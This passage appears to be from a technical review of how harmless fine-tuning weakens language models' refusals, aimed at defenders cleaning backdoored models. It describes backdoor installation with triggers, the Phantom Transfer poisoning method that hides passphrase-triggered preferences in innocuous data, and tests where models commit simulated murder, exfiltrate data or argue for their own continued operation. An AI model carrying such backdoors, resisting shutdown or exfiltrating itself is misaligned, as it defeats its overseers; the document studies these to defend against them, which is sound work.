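Better training settings might avoid most of the safety loss. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that this loss often comes from poor optimization choices rather than an inherent trade-off. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with different settings. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update and so works much like a larger batch. They trained for more epochs when gentler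 settings slowed the learning.

With the best settings, the larger Llama complied with 4.6 percent of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a common safety test, compared with 16.0 percent under the default settings. It also scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. With Alpaca, tuning the settings lowered compliance from 18.5 to 8.1 percent but also slightly lowered the MT-Bench score. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Dolly, compliance fell from 63.5 to 13.3 percent.

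Much of this improvement may have come from undoing the effect of small batches in the default settings. Kim and colleagues used batches of 8 on each of two processors, whereas Qi and colleagues had followed the official recommendation of 128. After training on Alpaca in batches of 128, the 2023 Llama model complied with 5.2 percent of the same AdvBench requests, compared with 8.1 percent for the later, tuned model. Both studies measured compliance by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases.

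A low compliance rate on AdvBench also doesn't prove that a model's refusals are intact. The 2023 model that complied with 5.2 percent of AdvBench requests had a harmfulness rate of 16.1 percent on the researchers' own 330 requests. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that tuning reduced Llama's compliance with disguised harmful requests only from 57.5 to 48.9 percent. The tuned model also answered fewer harmless requests written in the same style, so some of the apparent safety gain may be a general reluctance to answer.

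Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, deriving theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep as fine-tuning improves its abilities. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because bad settings can make a real trade-off much worse than necessary.

Kim and colleagues may be right about ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer can usually teach the model a task at a low learning rate by training for longer. Their advice is of limited use to a defender who wants to disrupt a backdoor without knowing where it is in the weights, because gentle training often leaves backdoors in place.

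### Length of training

In several experiments, more training did not consistently do more damage. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on Alpaca for one, three and five epochs and measured harmfulness rates of 31.8, 27.3 and 23.0 percent. Llama's rates were 16.1, 16.7 and 13.0 percent. Hawkins and colleagues likewise saw the sharpest changes in safety after one epoch, not three.

Kim and colleagues found that the effect of longer training depended on the learning rate. At 5e-5, compliance with harmful requests stayed high however many epochs they ran. At a lower rate, it fell from 15.6 to 8.6 percent as training continued, and the model stayed just as useful. They suggest that a high rate disrupts the model early in training, while a low rate lets it reach a state that is both useful and safe. They offer this as an explanation for why the 2023 study found that the number of epochs mattered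 little. But that study used 2e-5 when it fine-tuned Llama on harmless data, so a high rate cannot explain those results.

Qi and colleagues instead thought that a model trained repeatedly on the same examples overfits, meaning that it fits those examples too closely and gets worse at everything else, including answering harmful requests. Their judge gave a 5 only to answers that actually carried out the request, so a less capable model would look safer. A loss of ability cannot explain the later result, because Kim and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, however poor it was. In their runs, the model must have used refusal phrases more often as training went on.

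The training schedule could matter too. Kim and colleagues reduced the learning rate by 15 percent at intervals, which made the later epochs gentler than the first. Refusals can also weaken early in a run and partly recover later, as in some of Wang and colleagues' runs, so the result depends on when researchers test the model.

An extra epoch repeats examples the model has already seen, which may not have the same effect as new ones. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA protected refusals when they trained on a small amount of data, but protected them less as the amount grew. A long cleaning run on varied data might therefore weaken refusals more than the experiments on repeated epochs suggest.

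Much of the damage to refusals seems to happen early in fine-tuning. Even one epoch can weaken them, and training for several more does not necessarily weaken them further.

### Which harmless data does the damage

The choice of data can matter as much as the training settings. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Orca, a set of instructions with detailed explanations as answers. The model complied with none of the AdvBench requests after training on 15,000 examples, and with 0.19 percent after training on 50,000. Models trained on similar amounts of Dolly and Alpaca complied with 16.0 and 18.5 percent, respectively. The Orca-trained models also did at least as well on MT-Bench, so their low compliance was not due to a failure to learn.

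One explanation is that the effect depends on how closely the new data resembles the data that originally taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by safety-training Llama-2-7B themselves. They took about 7,800 harmful prompts with safe answers and used a model's internal representations to measure how similar each example was to the data they planned to fine-tune on later. They then safety-trained some models on the most similar examples, some on the least similar and some on a random selection, and fine-tuned all of them on harmless data.

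With 5,000 safety examples, each model started with a harmful compliance rate of about 7 percent. After training on Alpaca, the rate rose to 44.7 percent for the model given the most similar safety examples, 41.3 percent for the one given random examples and 39.7 percent for the one given the least similar. The order was the same after training on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. More similar safety data therefore seemed to make refusals more fragile, but the differences were small compared with the overall loss. With only 1,000 safety examples, the random selection did worst after training on Alpaca, which suggests a good deal of noise. The largest difference that Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.33 percentage points, comes from runs that also mixed safety examples into the later training.

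The Orca result seems to show the opposite. By a different measure of similarity, Orca was closer to a public safety data set than Dolly or Alpaca was, yet it did the least damage. Kim and colleagues note that even Orca's similarity was extremely low, and doubt that it explains much by itself. A defender who has downloaded a model rarely has its original safety data, so they usually cannot measure the similarity.

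Another possibility is that a few unusual examples do most of the damage. Guan and colleagues looked for outliers using a standard measure called self-influence, which estimates how much a training step on one example changes the model's loss on that same example. For an example z, it is the squared length of the gradient:

$$\text{Self-Inf}(z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta) = \lVert \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta) \rVert^2$$

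Harmless fine-tuning examples can be scored by how much the model has to change to fit them. Training on the 100 highest-scoring examples from Dolly or Alpaca weakened Llama's refusals far more than training on 100 random ones.

More than 90 percent of these high-scoring examples had exceptionally short answers. Training the model on random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also did serious damage. The researchers suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, and that short answers concentrate the training on those words. A version of the score that corrected for length found examples that did even more damage, so length was not the only factor. Even when such examples made up just 1 percent of a 2,000-example set, harmfulness rose significantly, especially with small batches.

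Uniform data may also be risky. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca's examples by their internal representations and took 100 from a cluster of requests for lists. Fine-tuning on these weakened Llama-2's refusals more than fine-tuning on 100 examples that other researchers had selected for their resemblance to harmful data.

But Guo and colleagues found that outliers are not necessary. They compared random examples with examples whose gradients conflicted strongly or weakly with the model's safety training, and all three groups did comparable damage. This contradicts the result for random examples in Guan and colleagues. One possible reason is that Guan's team used a model with Meta's extensive safety training, while Guo's team analyzed a model they had safety-trained themselves. Meta's training may have produced stronger refusals that only certain examples can weaken, while almost any data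 might weaken the refusals in Guo's model.

### Training that replaces refusals with answers

Wang and colleagues propose a more direct explanation, that the effect of a training example depends more on how it changes the model's behavior than on its topic. Training the model to answer a harmless request changes little if it already gives a similar answer. But if the model wrongly refuses the request, this training teaches it to replace a refusal with help, and it may then do the same with harmful requests.

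The comparison used three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. After training on ordinary Alpaca examples, the models' average harmfulness scores on AdvBench were between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. After training on harmless examples that replaced refusals with answers, the scores were between 2.08 and 2.82. Openly harmful examples raised them to between 4.59 and 4.74. Ordinary data did somewhat more damage on two other tests, with scores as high as 1.69, but always less than the data that trained away refusals.

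Not every data set of this kind had a large effect, and mixing a small proportion of such examples into ordinary data had little effect. The damage would be easy to miss, because an automated content filter flagged none of the examples as harmful and the 8B Llama still answered ordinary requests at almost the same rate as before.

This explanation fits the finding by Xue and colleagues that safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests because of their wording. Public data sets usually contain a few such requests. Before any fine-tuning, the 8B Llama refused 3 percent of a sample of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A more cautious model would refuse more of them, and training on the same data might weaken its refusals more.

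Before cleaning, a defender can check for this by giving the suspect model every prompt in the cleaning data and leaving out those it refuses. It also seems sensible to remove very short answers and avoid data that is mostly in one format. None of this requires knowing the trigger. Wang and colleagues caution that counting refusals can miss examples that the model came close to refusing.

Protecting refusals can conflict with removing backdoors, however. The training data that removed backdoors best had answers in the voice of a pirate, which differ from the model's usual answers from the first word. If refusals depend on the first few words, training on pirate answers could weaken them more than training on ordinary answers would. The model could also keep refusing just as often, but in pirate speech.

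There is little evidence on whether fine-tuning on pirate data weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues gave models a new identity by fine-tuning them on ten examples with no openly harmful content, and after five epochs Llama complied fully with 72.1 percent of harmful requests. But that identity was an agent that obeyed every instruction, and pirate data doesn't teach a model to do that. A defender who wants to use pirate data would have to test refusals directly.

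### Comparison with the rates used to remove backdoors

Qi and colleagues tested full fine-tuning at learning rates of 2e-5 and 5e-5. The replicators of *Sleeper Agents* used similar rates, 3e-5 and 5e-5, when they tried full fine-tuning on the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove. At 5e-5, harmless training left Llama-2 complying fully with 31.5 to 46.4 percent of harmful requests, depending on the batch size, while the same rate failed to remove the replicators' backdoor. A defender using full fine-tuning could therefore lose many of the model's refusals and still have the backdoor.

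In their LoRA runs to remove the backdoor, the replicators used learning rates from 3e-4 to 1e-3, three to ten times the 1e-4 that Qi and colleagues used to train a LoRA on Alpaca. Qi and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 25.2 percent after that training, and a similar 23.6 percent after full fine-tuning at a fifth of the learning rate (2e-5) with the same batch size of 16. Wang and colleagues also used LoRA, at a learning rate well below those of the removal runs, so their finding that ordinary data does little damage may not hold for aggressive fine-tuning.

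As a rule of thumb, LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so the removal runs correspond to full fine-tuning at between 3e-5 and 1e-4. The lower end falls within the range that Qi and colleagues tested, but the upper end is twice their highest rate. The conversion is approximate, partly because LoRA also has a scaling factor that multiplies the effect of the added matrices. Hawkins and colleagues set the learning rate to 5e-5 and the scaling factor to 8, which they treat as an effective rate of about 4e-4. When they reduced the factor to 2, Gemma-3-1B complied with 44.1 percent of harmful requests after English training, down from 65.5 percent with the factor at 8 but still well above the original model's 30.2 percent.

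It is unclear whether LoRA protects refusals by itself. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-2 complied with 3.7 percent of AdvBench requests after LoRA training on Dolly, compared with 16.0 percent after full fine-tuning at their default settings. The 2023 comparison showed no such advantage. LoRA may seem safer in some studies only because it changed the model less. If so, a defender who raises the learning rate until the backdoor disappears would lose that protection.

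The fastest removal also took fewer steps than the 2023 runs, under 32 compared with about 390 at the official batch size. Such a short run might spare some refusals, but the low number of steps is not much reassurance, because 100 examples were enough to cause severe damage in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

### How far the results apply to a backdoored model

Installing a backdoor takes at least one extra round of training, which may have changed the model's refusals. Half of the examples the replicators used to install their backdoor were ordinary questions with ordinary answers, much like Qi and colleagues' data, and they trained the 70B Llama at the same learning rate. Some of the model's refusals could therefore have disappeared before cleaning began, and cleaning would then appear to do less damage than it would to a model with its refusals intact.

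An attacker may also have strengthened the refusals to hide the backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful requests that ended in a trigger and had harmful answers, and on 100 harmful requests that had no trigger and were answered with refusals. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 63.3 percent with the trigger. Without it, the rate was 4.2 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the original model, so an ordinary safety test would have found almost nothing wrong.

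Refusals learned from such recent, narrow training might respond to cleaning differently from those learned in the original safety training. Souly and colleagues built a similar backdoor into an 8B Llama model, and its refusals appeared to survive fine-tuning on about 100,000 harmless examples at a learning rate of 5e-5. Llama-2 lost many of its refusals at that rate, but the two experiments differ in many other ways, so recent refusal training is only one possible reason for the different results.

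Fine-tuning to remove a backdoor might make some models safer. Guan and colleagues weakened Llama-2's refusals with their selected examples, then trained it on 2,000 ordinary ones. Most of the harmfulness remained. But when the second data set was very different from the first, higher learning rates reduced the harmfulness more sharply, which the researchers attribute to catastrophic forgetting. If an attacker had weakened a model's refusals while installing a backdoor, aggressive fine-tuning could undo some of that damage while also weakening the original safety training.

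A defender cannot separate these effects with a single measurement after cleaning. The backdoored model's harmful compliance rate just before cleaning is also needed. If the developer's original release is available, it serves as the matched clean control, and the defender needs its rate before and after the same cleaning.

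## Experiments on recovering what the training took away

A model that complies with more harmful requests after fine-tuning to remove a backdoor may have lost its refusals permanently, or the fine-tuning may only be suppressing them. Abilities that seem lost, and the backdoor itself, may also be either gone or suppressed. Researchers can test which by briefly training the model again on unrelated data. If a behavior returns, the model must have kept most of what the behavior needs, because the new data could not have taught it from scratch.

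Suppressed abilities are easy to restore, which makes aggressive cleaning more attractive. But the same is true of a suppressed backdoor, and a defender might restore one by accident.

### Erased or suppressed

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model still holds facts it seems to have forgotten. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers took copies saved during this run, retrained each one on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to almost 100 percent for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96 percent for the copy from the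 end. The model had kept most of the facts but had stopped using them to answer the old questions.

A few examples also restored refusals. After training on ten examples of an obedient identity, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused none of the AdvBench requests, and training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99 percent. Ten examples could hardly have recreated Meta's safety training, so much of it had probably survived. But the evidence is weaker than for the biographies, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would get the same score.

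In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers overlapped only with those in B. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the new training continued, and then declined slowly and permanently. The new training included nothing from A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

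The researchers explain the collapse with a simplified model of memory. Let h_a be the internal representation of an old fact. Early in the new training, it moves at a rate of approximately

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha \, \bar{\delta}_B$$

where α measures how much the stored facts have in common and the last term is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the representations move together and the differences between them survive. Once the model has learned the new facts, a normalization step in the network reverses this shared movement. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up, and they cause the lasting loss. When the researchers subtracted the shared movement from their trained model, the collapse disappeared.

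A single test score therefore cannot show whether a model has lost something or only lost access to it. The collapse and recovery also resemble the way backdoors return in some cleaning runs. But Palit and colleagues studied recall of facts, and backdoors may behave differently.

### Why another model's answers lower ability

The group that replicated *Sleeper Agents* attributed much of the capability loss in their models to off-model data, and later investigated why such data does damage. They used LoRA to train several models on other models' answers to Alpaca's everyday instructions. Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up, but some models did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, which require long chains of reasoning, while MMLU requires only a single-letter answer.

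Qwen models also lost ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both stronger, so imitating a weaker model cannot fully explain the damage. The damage did not depend much on how predictable the new text was to the model. Lists of three-digit numbers were less predictable to it than ordinary answers, yet training on them did much less harm.

The group also considered whether the training simply added noise to the weights. They trained a model on a mixture of its own answers and another model's, with a label in the system prompt showing which model each answer came from. The trained model did worse at mathematics under the other model's label but not under its own, whereas noise in the weights would have made it worse under both.

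The researchers tentatively concluded that off-model data pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which it uses badly. Qwen models normally format their mathematics heavily, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8B Llama. Performance improved when the researchers started an answer with some of the original model's text. A little training on everyday answers that the model had written before the damage usually restored its scores quickly, even though those answers were unrelated to the tests.

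After full fine-tuning on off-model data, the Qwen models regained all the performance they had lost, but the 70B Llama regained only some. A damaged Qwen model did better with up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, but it never quite matched the original.

Training a model on pirate answers it had written itself did little harm, except on IFEval. If this training also removed backdoors, a defender could use it to avoid much of the capability loss, but these experiments did not involve backdoors.

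De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) also found support for this explanation in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, where they kept the content of the training answers fixed and varied which model rewrote them. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals and, in a separate experiment, to argue for its own continued operation. The original model scored about 73 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It scored between 67 and 69 percent after training on rewrites by itself or a larger Qwen model, and between 57 and 60 percent after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet-5. MMLU scores showed no clear difference, so a defender who relied on that test could miss the damage.

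Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites also instilled both traits more strongly than training on the model's own rewrites did. Defenders face a similar trade-off, because the data that changes a model's behavior the most may also reduce its abilities the most.

### Reminder training

The group that built the 15 backdoors tried to avoid this trade-off. They first cleaned a backdoored model with another model's answers, then trained it for a few steps on answers it had written before the cleaning. They call the second stage reminder training because it is meant to bring back the model's usual way of reasoning.

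The researchers installed the same 15 backdoors in Qwen3-30B-A3B by full fine-tuning, then trained it on pirate answers from Llama-3.1-8B at a learning rate of 3e-4 to remove them. Reminder training often restored the MATH-500 score with little increase in the trigger rate. On average, it gave a better trade-off between MATH-500 score and trigger rate than pirate training alone.

When the researchers tested some of the models every ten steps, both ability and backdoor removal seemed to be best after the first ten, which used only 320 examples. Such short training may also explain why the backdoors stayed mostly suppressed, whereas those in the Llama models came back after the models were trained to stop talking like pirates.

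The researchers also trained the model on both kinds of answer at once. Half of the examples paired an ordinary question with Llama's answer. The other half added a marker to the question and used the backdoored model's own answer. They hoped this would remove the backdoor while preserving the model's full ability whenever the marker appeared, but it did worse than pirate training alone. One possible reason is that the marked examples taught the model to keep its old behavior when a prompt contained an odd string, and a backdoor trigger is often an odd string.

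All of these methods would probably do somewhat worse for a real defender, because the researchers chose the best saved copies using trigger rates that a defender could not measure. This matters less here because they saw no substantial return of the backdoor in these runs. They tested only one pair of models, and they measured MATH-500 scores and trigger rates but not refusals.

### Answers written by a backdoored model

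Reminder training requires the defender to train on text from the model they suspect, and even answers that look normal can pass on a hidden trait.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then deleted every answer that a word filter or a judging model flagged as referring to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, one explained an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary."

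They trained other models on these answers and asked them to name their favorite things. With Reagan as the target, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96 percent in Qwen3-14B, compared with zero in both after training on clean answers. Rewriting every answer with a different model did not reliably stop the transfer. The researchers also made the preference appear only after a passphrase, and the data filters missed that version too.

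It is unclear how much this threatens reminder training. The model that wrote these answers was always following an instruction to love the target, whereas a backdoored model's hidden behavior should be inactive without its trigger. But reminder training feeds the answers back to a cleaned copy of the same model, and in earlier experiments on this kind of transfer, known as subliminal learning, traits passed most easily between models with the same starting weights. The 15 backdoors mostly stayed suppressed, but nobody had tried to plant anything in their reminder data.

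The group that developed reminder training suggests repeating a small number of distinct examples many times, which would give an attacker less text to use. This may not help much, because Draganov and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. In reminder training, the suspect model writes all of the examples. Still, 320 examples is far fewer than Draganov and colleagues tested, and may be too few to carry a trait.

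The choice of questions could also matter. Training on answers to very open-ended prompts made a model name the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20 percent for moderately open-ended ones. A defender could therefore use questions with only a few reasonable answers, although these might be worse at restoring the model's reasoning style.

### Ability restored, alignment undone

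The closest evidence on safety comes from another part of the July 2026 study by de la Fuente and Conmy. They worked with a Qwen3-32B model that had no backdoor and an existing method of alignment training that teaches it to answer according to a written philosophy about impermanence. The training data was 9,963 off-model answers by Claude Opus.

The misalignment test puts the model in simulated situations where it could cause harm for its own benefit. Some scenarios test how often it commits murder, and others how often it moves data or a model out of a protected system without permission (exfiltration). The score is the average of the two rates, each based on 300 runs. The test doesn't include ordinary harmful requests from users, so it doesn't measure refusals.

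Replay means training a model on answers it wrote itself. The researchers used 2,956 of the original Qwen3-32B's answers to everyday instructions and compared two ways of adding them.

| Training | GPQA score | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 40–46% |
| Alignment answers only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Alignment answers, then replay | 71% | 41% |
| Alignment answers and replay mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |

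Replay restored the GPQA score whether it was mixed in from the start or added afterwards. Mixing it in from the start kept the misalignment rate low, but adding it afterwards returned the rate to about where it had started. The figures for mixed-in replay are averages over three runs, and those for replay added afterwards come from a separate, earlier run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

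The source of the answers also mattered. When Sonnet's answers to the same everyday instructions were mixed in from the start, misalignment stayed at about 1 percent, but the GPQA score was only 39 percent. Harmless data alone was therefore not enough to preserve ability. The GPQA score fell partly because the models sometimes gave no final answer, but they also did worse than the original on the questions they finished.

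The researchers then tested how well completed alignment training survives later harmless training. They used two publicly released versions of Qwen3-32B. One had trained only on the alignment answers, and the other had first trained on documents about the philosophy. Both then trained on everyday instructions with answers in the model's own style of reasoning. The share of the alignment effect that this undid is

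$$\text{share undone} = \frac{m_{\text{later}} - m_{\text{aligned}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{aligned}}}$$

where m is the misalignment rate of the original model, the aligned model, or the aligned model after the harmless training. If alignment training had lowered the rate from 43 to 10 percent, for example, undoing 88 percent of the effect would raise it again to about 39 percent.

As GPQA scores recovered, the model trained only on alignment answers lost 88 percent of the effect at its worst point, while the model trained on the documents first lost 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat them as strong evidence of the direction but not as precise estimates. The test can also be unreliable. In one comparison, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between models shrank to 0.2 when the researchers tested them in the same session.

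Alignment that a model learns earlier may last better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems at different stages. When the documents were included from the start, the models chose the misaligned answer to 5.9 percent of multiple-choice questions before chat training and 9.6 percent after it. When the documents came only at the end of pretraining, the rate rose from 0.6 percent to 12.6 percent. Models without the documents ended at 29.2 percent, so both approaches helped. The tests before and after chat training presented the questions differently, so the size of each rise is uncertain.

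The 88 percent figure does not predict how many refusals a defender would lose through reminder training. The replay answers in the Qwen3-32B experiment came from the original model, which had not learned the philosophy, so training on them may have pulled the aligned model back toward its old behavior. A backdoored model usually still refuses harmful requests before cleaning, so training on its earlier answers might help restore its refusals, although everyday answers contain few of them.

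The experiment applies more directly to a defender who retrains refusals after removing the backdoor and only then tries to restore the model's abilities, because that last step could undo the new safety training. Mixing the model's own answers into the safety training from the start looks safer.

In the table, the two models with replay have almost the same GPQA score, but one misbehaved about ten times as often as the other. A recovered capability score therefore does not show whether safety has recovered.

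### Refusal and the detection of harm

A model can stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer recognizes them, or because it recognizes them and complies anyway. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied this in three models that accept speech. They used LoRA to fine-tune the models on harmless spoken questions and answers, selecting the examples that the models' audio components represented as most similar to harmful requests.

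The table shows how often each model complied with spoken AdvBench requests and its accuracy on Big-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. The researchers chose badly affected versions of each model for these comparisons. In the "with instruction" column, a system prompt told the fine-tuned model to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | With instruction | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
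|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 65.6% | 0% | 63.7% | 58.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 24.4% | 0% | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 30.1% | 0.6% | 59.5% | 60.2% |

The researchers compared activity inside Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on requests that the original model had refused with activity on those it had answered. The difference was a refusal signal, which was strong in the later layers of the original models. In one fine-tuned version of Audio Flamingo 3, the signal fell from about 186 to 8 on their scale, and the model complied with 32 percent of harmful requests. The signal is less trustworthy for Qwen2.5-Omni because the original model had complied with only one request to compare against.

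Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but had stopped refusing. They reason that the component that turns sound into input for the language model was frozen during training, so it passed on the same information as before. That shows only that the information reached the language model, which had changed and might no longer have used it to recognize harm.

The effect of the system prompt is better evidence that the model could still recognize harmful requests, since otherwise it would have had trouble following an instruction to refuse them. But it could have simply refused everything, so a full test would also need harmless requests. A defender also cannot count on a system prompt to help after every kind of cleaning, because one of the methods tried on the 15 backdoors worked by teaching the model to disregard its system prompt.

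The researchers believe that text models differ, because fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal in the same weights. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for detection directly in a text model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found evidence against this. After harmless fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts still produced clearly separate patterns of internal activity, but the activity on harmful prompts had moved toward the pattern associated with compliance. The question isn't settled, because the evidence for separation comes from plots of a single model.

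If detection usually survives, lost refusals may be fairly easy to restore. But they do not necessarily return when ability does, and ability may never have fallen. Qwen2.5-Omni scored slightly higher on the reasoning test after fine-tuning, while its compliance with harmful requests rose from almost zero to 30 percent.

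## Theory of why large updates reach safety behavior

Fine-tuning on harmless data can leave a model's abilities nearly intact and still remove many of its refusals. Several researchers explain this by proposing that refusals depend on only a few of the directions in which a model's weights can move, and that the weights tend to drift in those directions during training even when the data has nothing to do with safety.

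### Sensitive directions in weight space

A model with two weights can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with one weight as the horizontal position and the other as the vertical. A model with 8 billion weights is a point in a space of 8 billion dimensions. Fine-tuning moves the point from its starting position θ* to a new position θ, and the displacement Δθ = θ − θ* gives the change in each weight.

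Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, score a safety behavior by how much probability the model gives to the right answers:

$$u(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is a request, y is the answer the developers want, and π is the model's probability of giving that answer. For refusals, x is a dangerous request and y is a refusal. The damage from fine-tuning, Δu, is the drop in the natural log of π. If the probability of a refusal falls from 99 to 50 percent, the damage is about 0.68.

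The gradient of log π shows how strongly each weight affects the answer. The Fisher information matrix, F, averages the products of these gradients over many requests and answers:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

For any direction v of length 1, the number vᵀFv measures how sensitive the behavior is to movement along v. When it is near zero, the weights can move some way in that direction without affecting refusals. For small displacements, the damage is approximately

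$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The formula has no term proportional to Δθ because Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts at the best possible point for the behavior, where the slope is zero, as at the bottom of a bowl. F describes how steeply the bowl curves up in each direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a move of length 0.1 does damage of 0.5 in the first direction and 0.00005 in the second. Doubling the length of either move quadruples the damage.

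Measurements suggest that the curvature for refusals is very uneven. Guo and colleagues estimated F separately for each part of an 8B Llama and added up the 64 largest curvatures in each. The most sensitive direction in each part accounted for 49 percent of that total for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science questions. Springer and colleagues also found that a few directions dominated in the models they tested.

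Both groups used 100 safety examples, and an estimate from 100 examples can't have more than 100 sensitive directions, whatever the model. The comparison with science questions is more informative because it used the same number of examples. But refusals tend to be worded alike, which could make their gradients unusually similar.

### Why a random update should do little harm

If only a few directions matter, an update in a random direction should almost always miss them. Springer and colleagues prove that a random move of length r in a space of n dimensions does average damage of about

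$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \approx \frac{r^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

where Tr(F) is the curvature added up over all directions. The n appears because a random move spreads its squared length evenly, so each direction gets 1/n of it on average. If 100 of 8 billion directions were sensitive, they would together receive about one 80-millionth of the squared length.

Fine-tuning damages safety behavior far more than random updates would, so its updates can't be random with respect to safety. Springer and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which removing a specific 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety behavior, while removing a random 3 percent had little effect.

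*MixSD* shows how much direction matters for ability. *MixSD* (2026) is a study of how to teach models new facts without damaging what they already know. The researchers compared about 40 saved copies of each of three Qwen3 models. For each copy, they calculated how much curvature its update had met relative to a random update:

$$R = \frac{\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta \,/\, \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(F)/n}$$

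A random update has an R of about 1. Lost ability (F) had a correlation with R of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 for the three models, but its correlation with the squared length of the update was only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. This suggests that the size of an update is a poor guide to the damage it does. However, F was measured with tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so the result may not carry over to refusals.

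### How training can bend toward sensitive directions

If fine-tuning data pushes directly on the sensitive directions from the first training step, the displacement along them grows in proportion to training time t, and the damage grows with t squared. Springer and colleagues are more interested in training that initially points away from the sensitive directions but reaches them anyway.

A model with two weights, w and s, shows how this can happen. Suppose that refusals depend only on s, that both weights start at zero, and that the fine-tuning loss is

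$$L = -w + ws$$

At first, gradient descent raises w and leaves s unchanged, so the update looks harmless. But once w is above zero, lowering s also reduces the loss, so training starts to lower s. Early on, w is about t and s is about −t²/2. If the damage to refusals is ½ks², where k is the curvature, it is then about kt⁴/8.

The general argument follows the same steps. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting point, and ∇g the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short time, the displacement is

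$$\theta(t) - \theta^{*} = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

The first term is the initial direction of training, and the second is the bend in its path. Springer and colleagues set out three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Nearly all the curvature for refusals must lie in a few directions, the initial gradient must have almost no component along them, and the bend must point into them with at least some strength γ. The first term then contributes almost nothing to the damage. The second moves the model into the sensitive directions by an amount that grows with t², and squaring that displacement gives

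$$\Delta u \geq c\,\gamma^2 t^4$$

for some constant c. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16, and tripling it multiplies the bound by 81. If the bound were 0.001 at some point, it would be 0.016 after twice as much training and 0.081 after three times as much. Training that pushed directly on the sensitive directions would only multiply the damage by 4 and 9. Springer and colleagues think this explains why refusals can seem to fail suddenly after a period of apparent stability. However, the bound is only a minimum, so the actual damage could be larger and grow at a different rate.

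### Problems with the bound

The damage that Springer and colleagues describe as inevitable is inevitable only if their conditions hold. They did not measure γ, because that would take too much computation for a large model, so they did not show that ordinary fine-tuning bends toward the sensitive directions.

The bound also depends on the assumption that the model starts out giving exactly the ideal answers. An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption, that the damage is at least the amount given by the local formula minus a small error. Training must also follow a smooth path, as if it took infinitely many tiny steps. Even then, the bound applies only after the bend outweighs any small initial push and before higher-order effects dominate.

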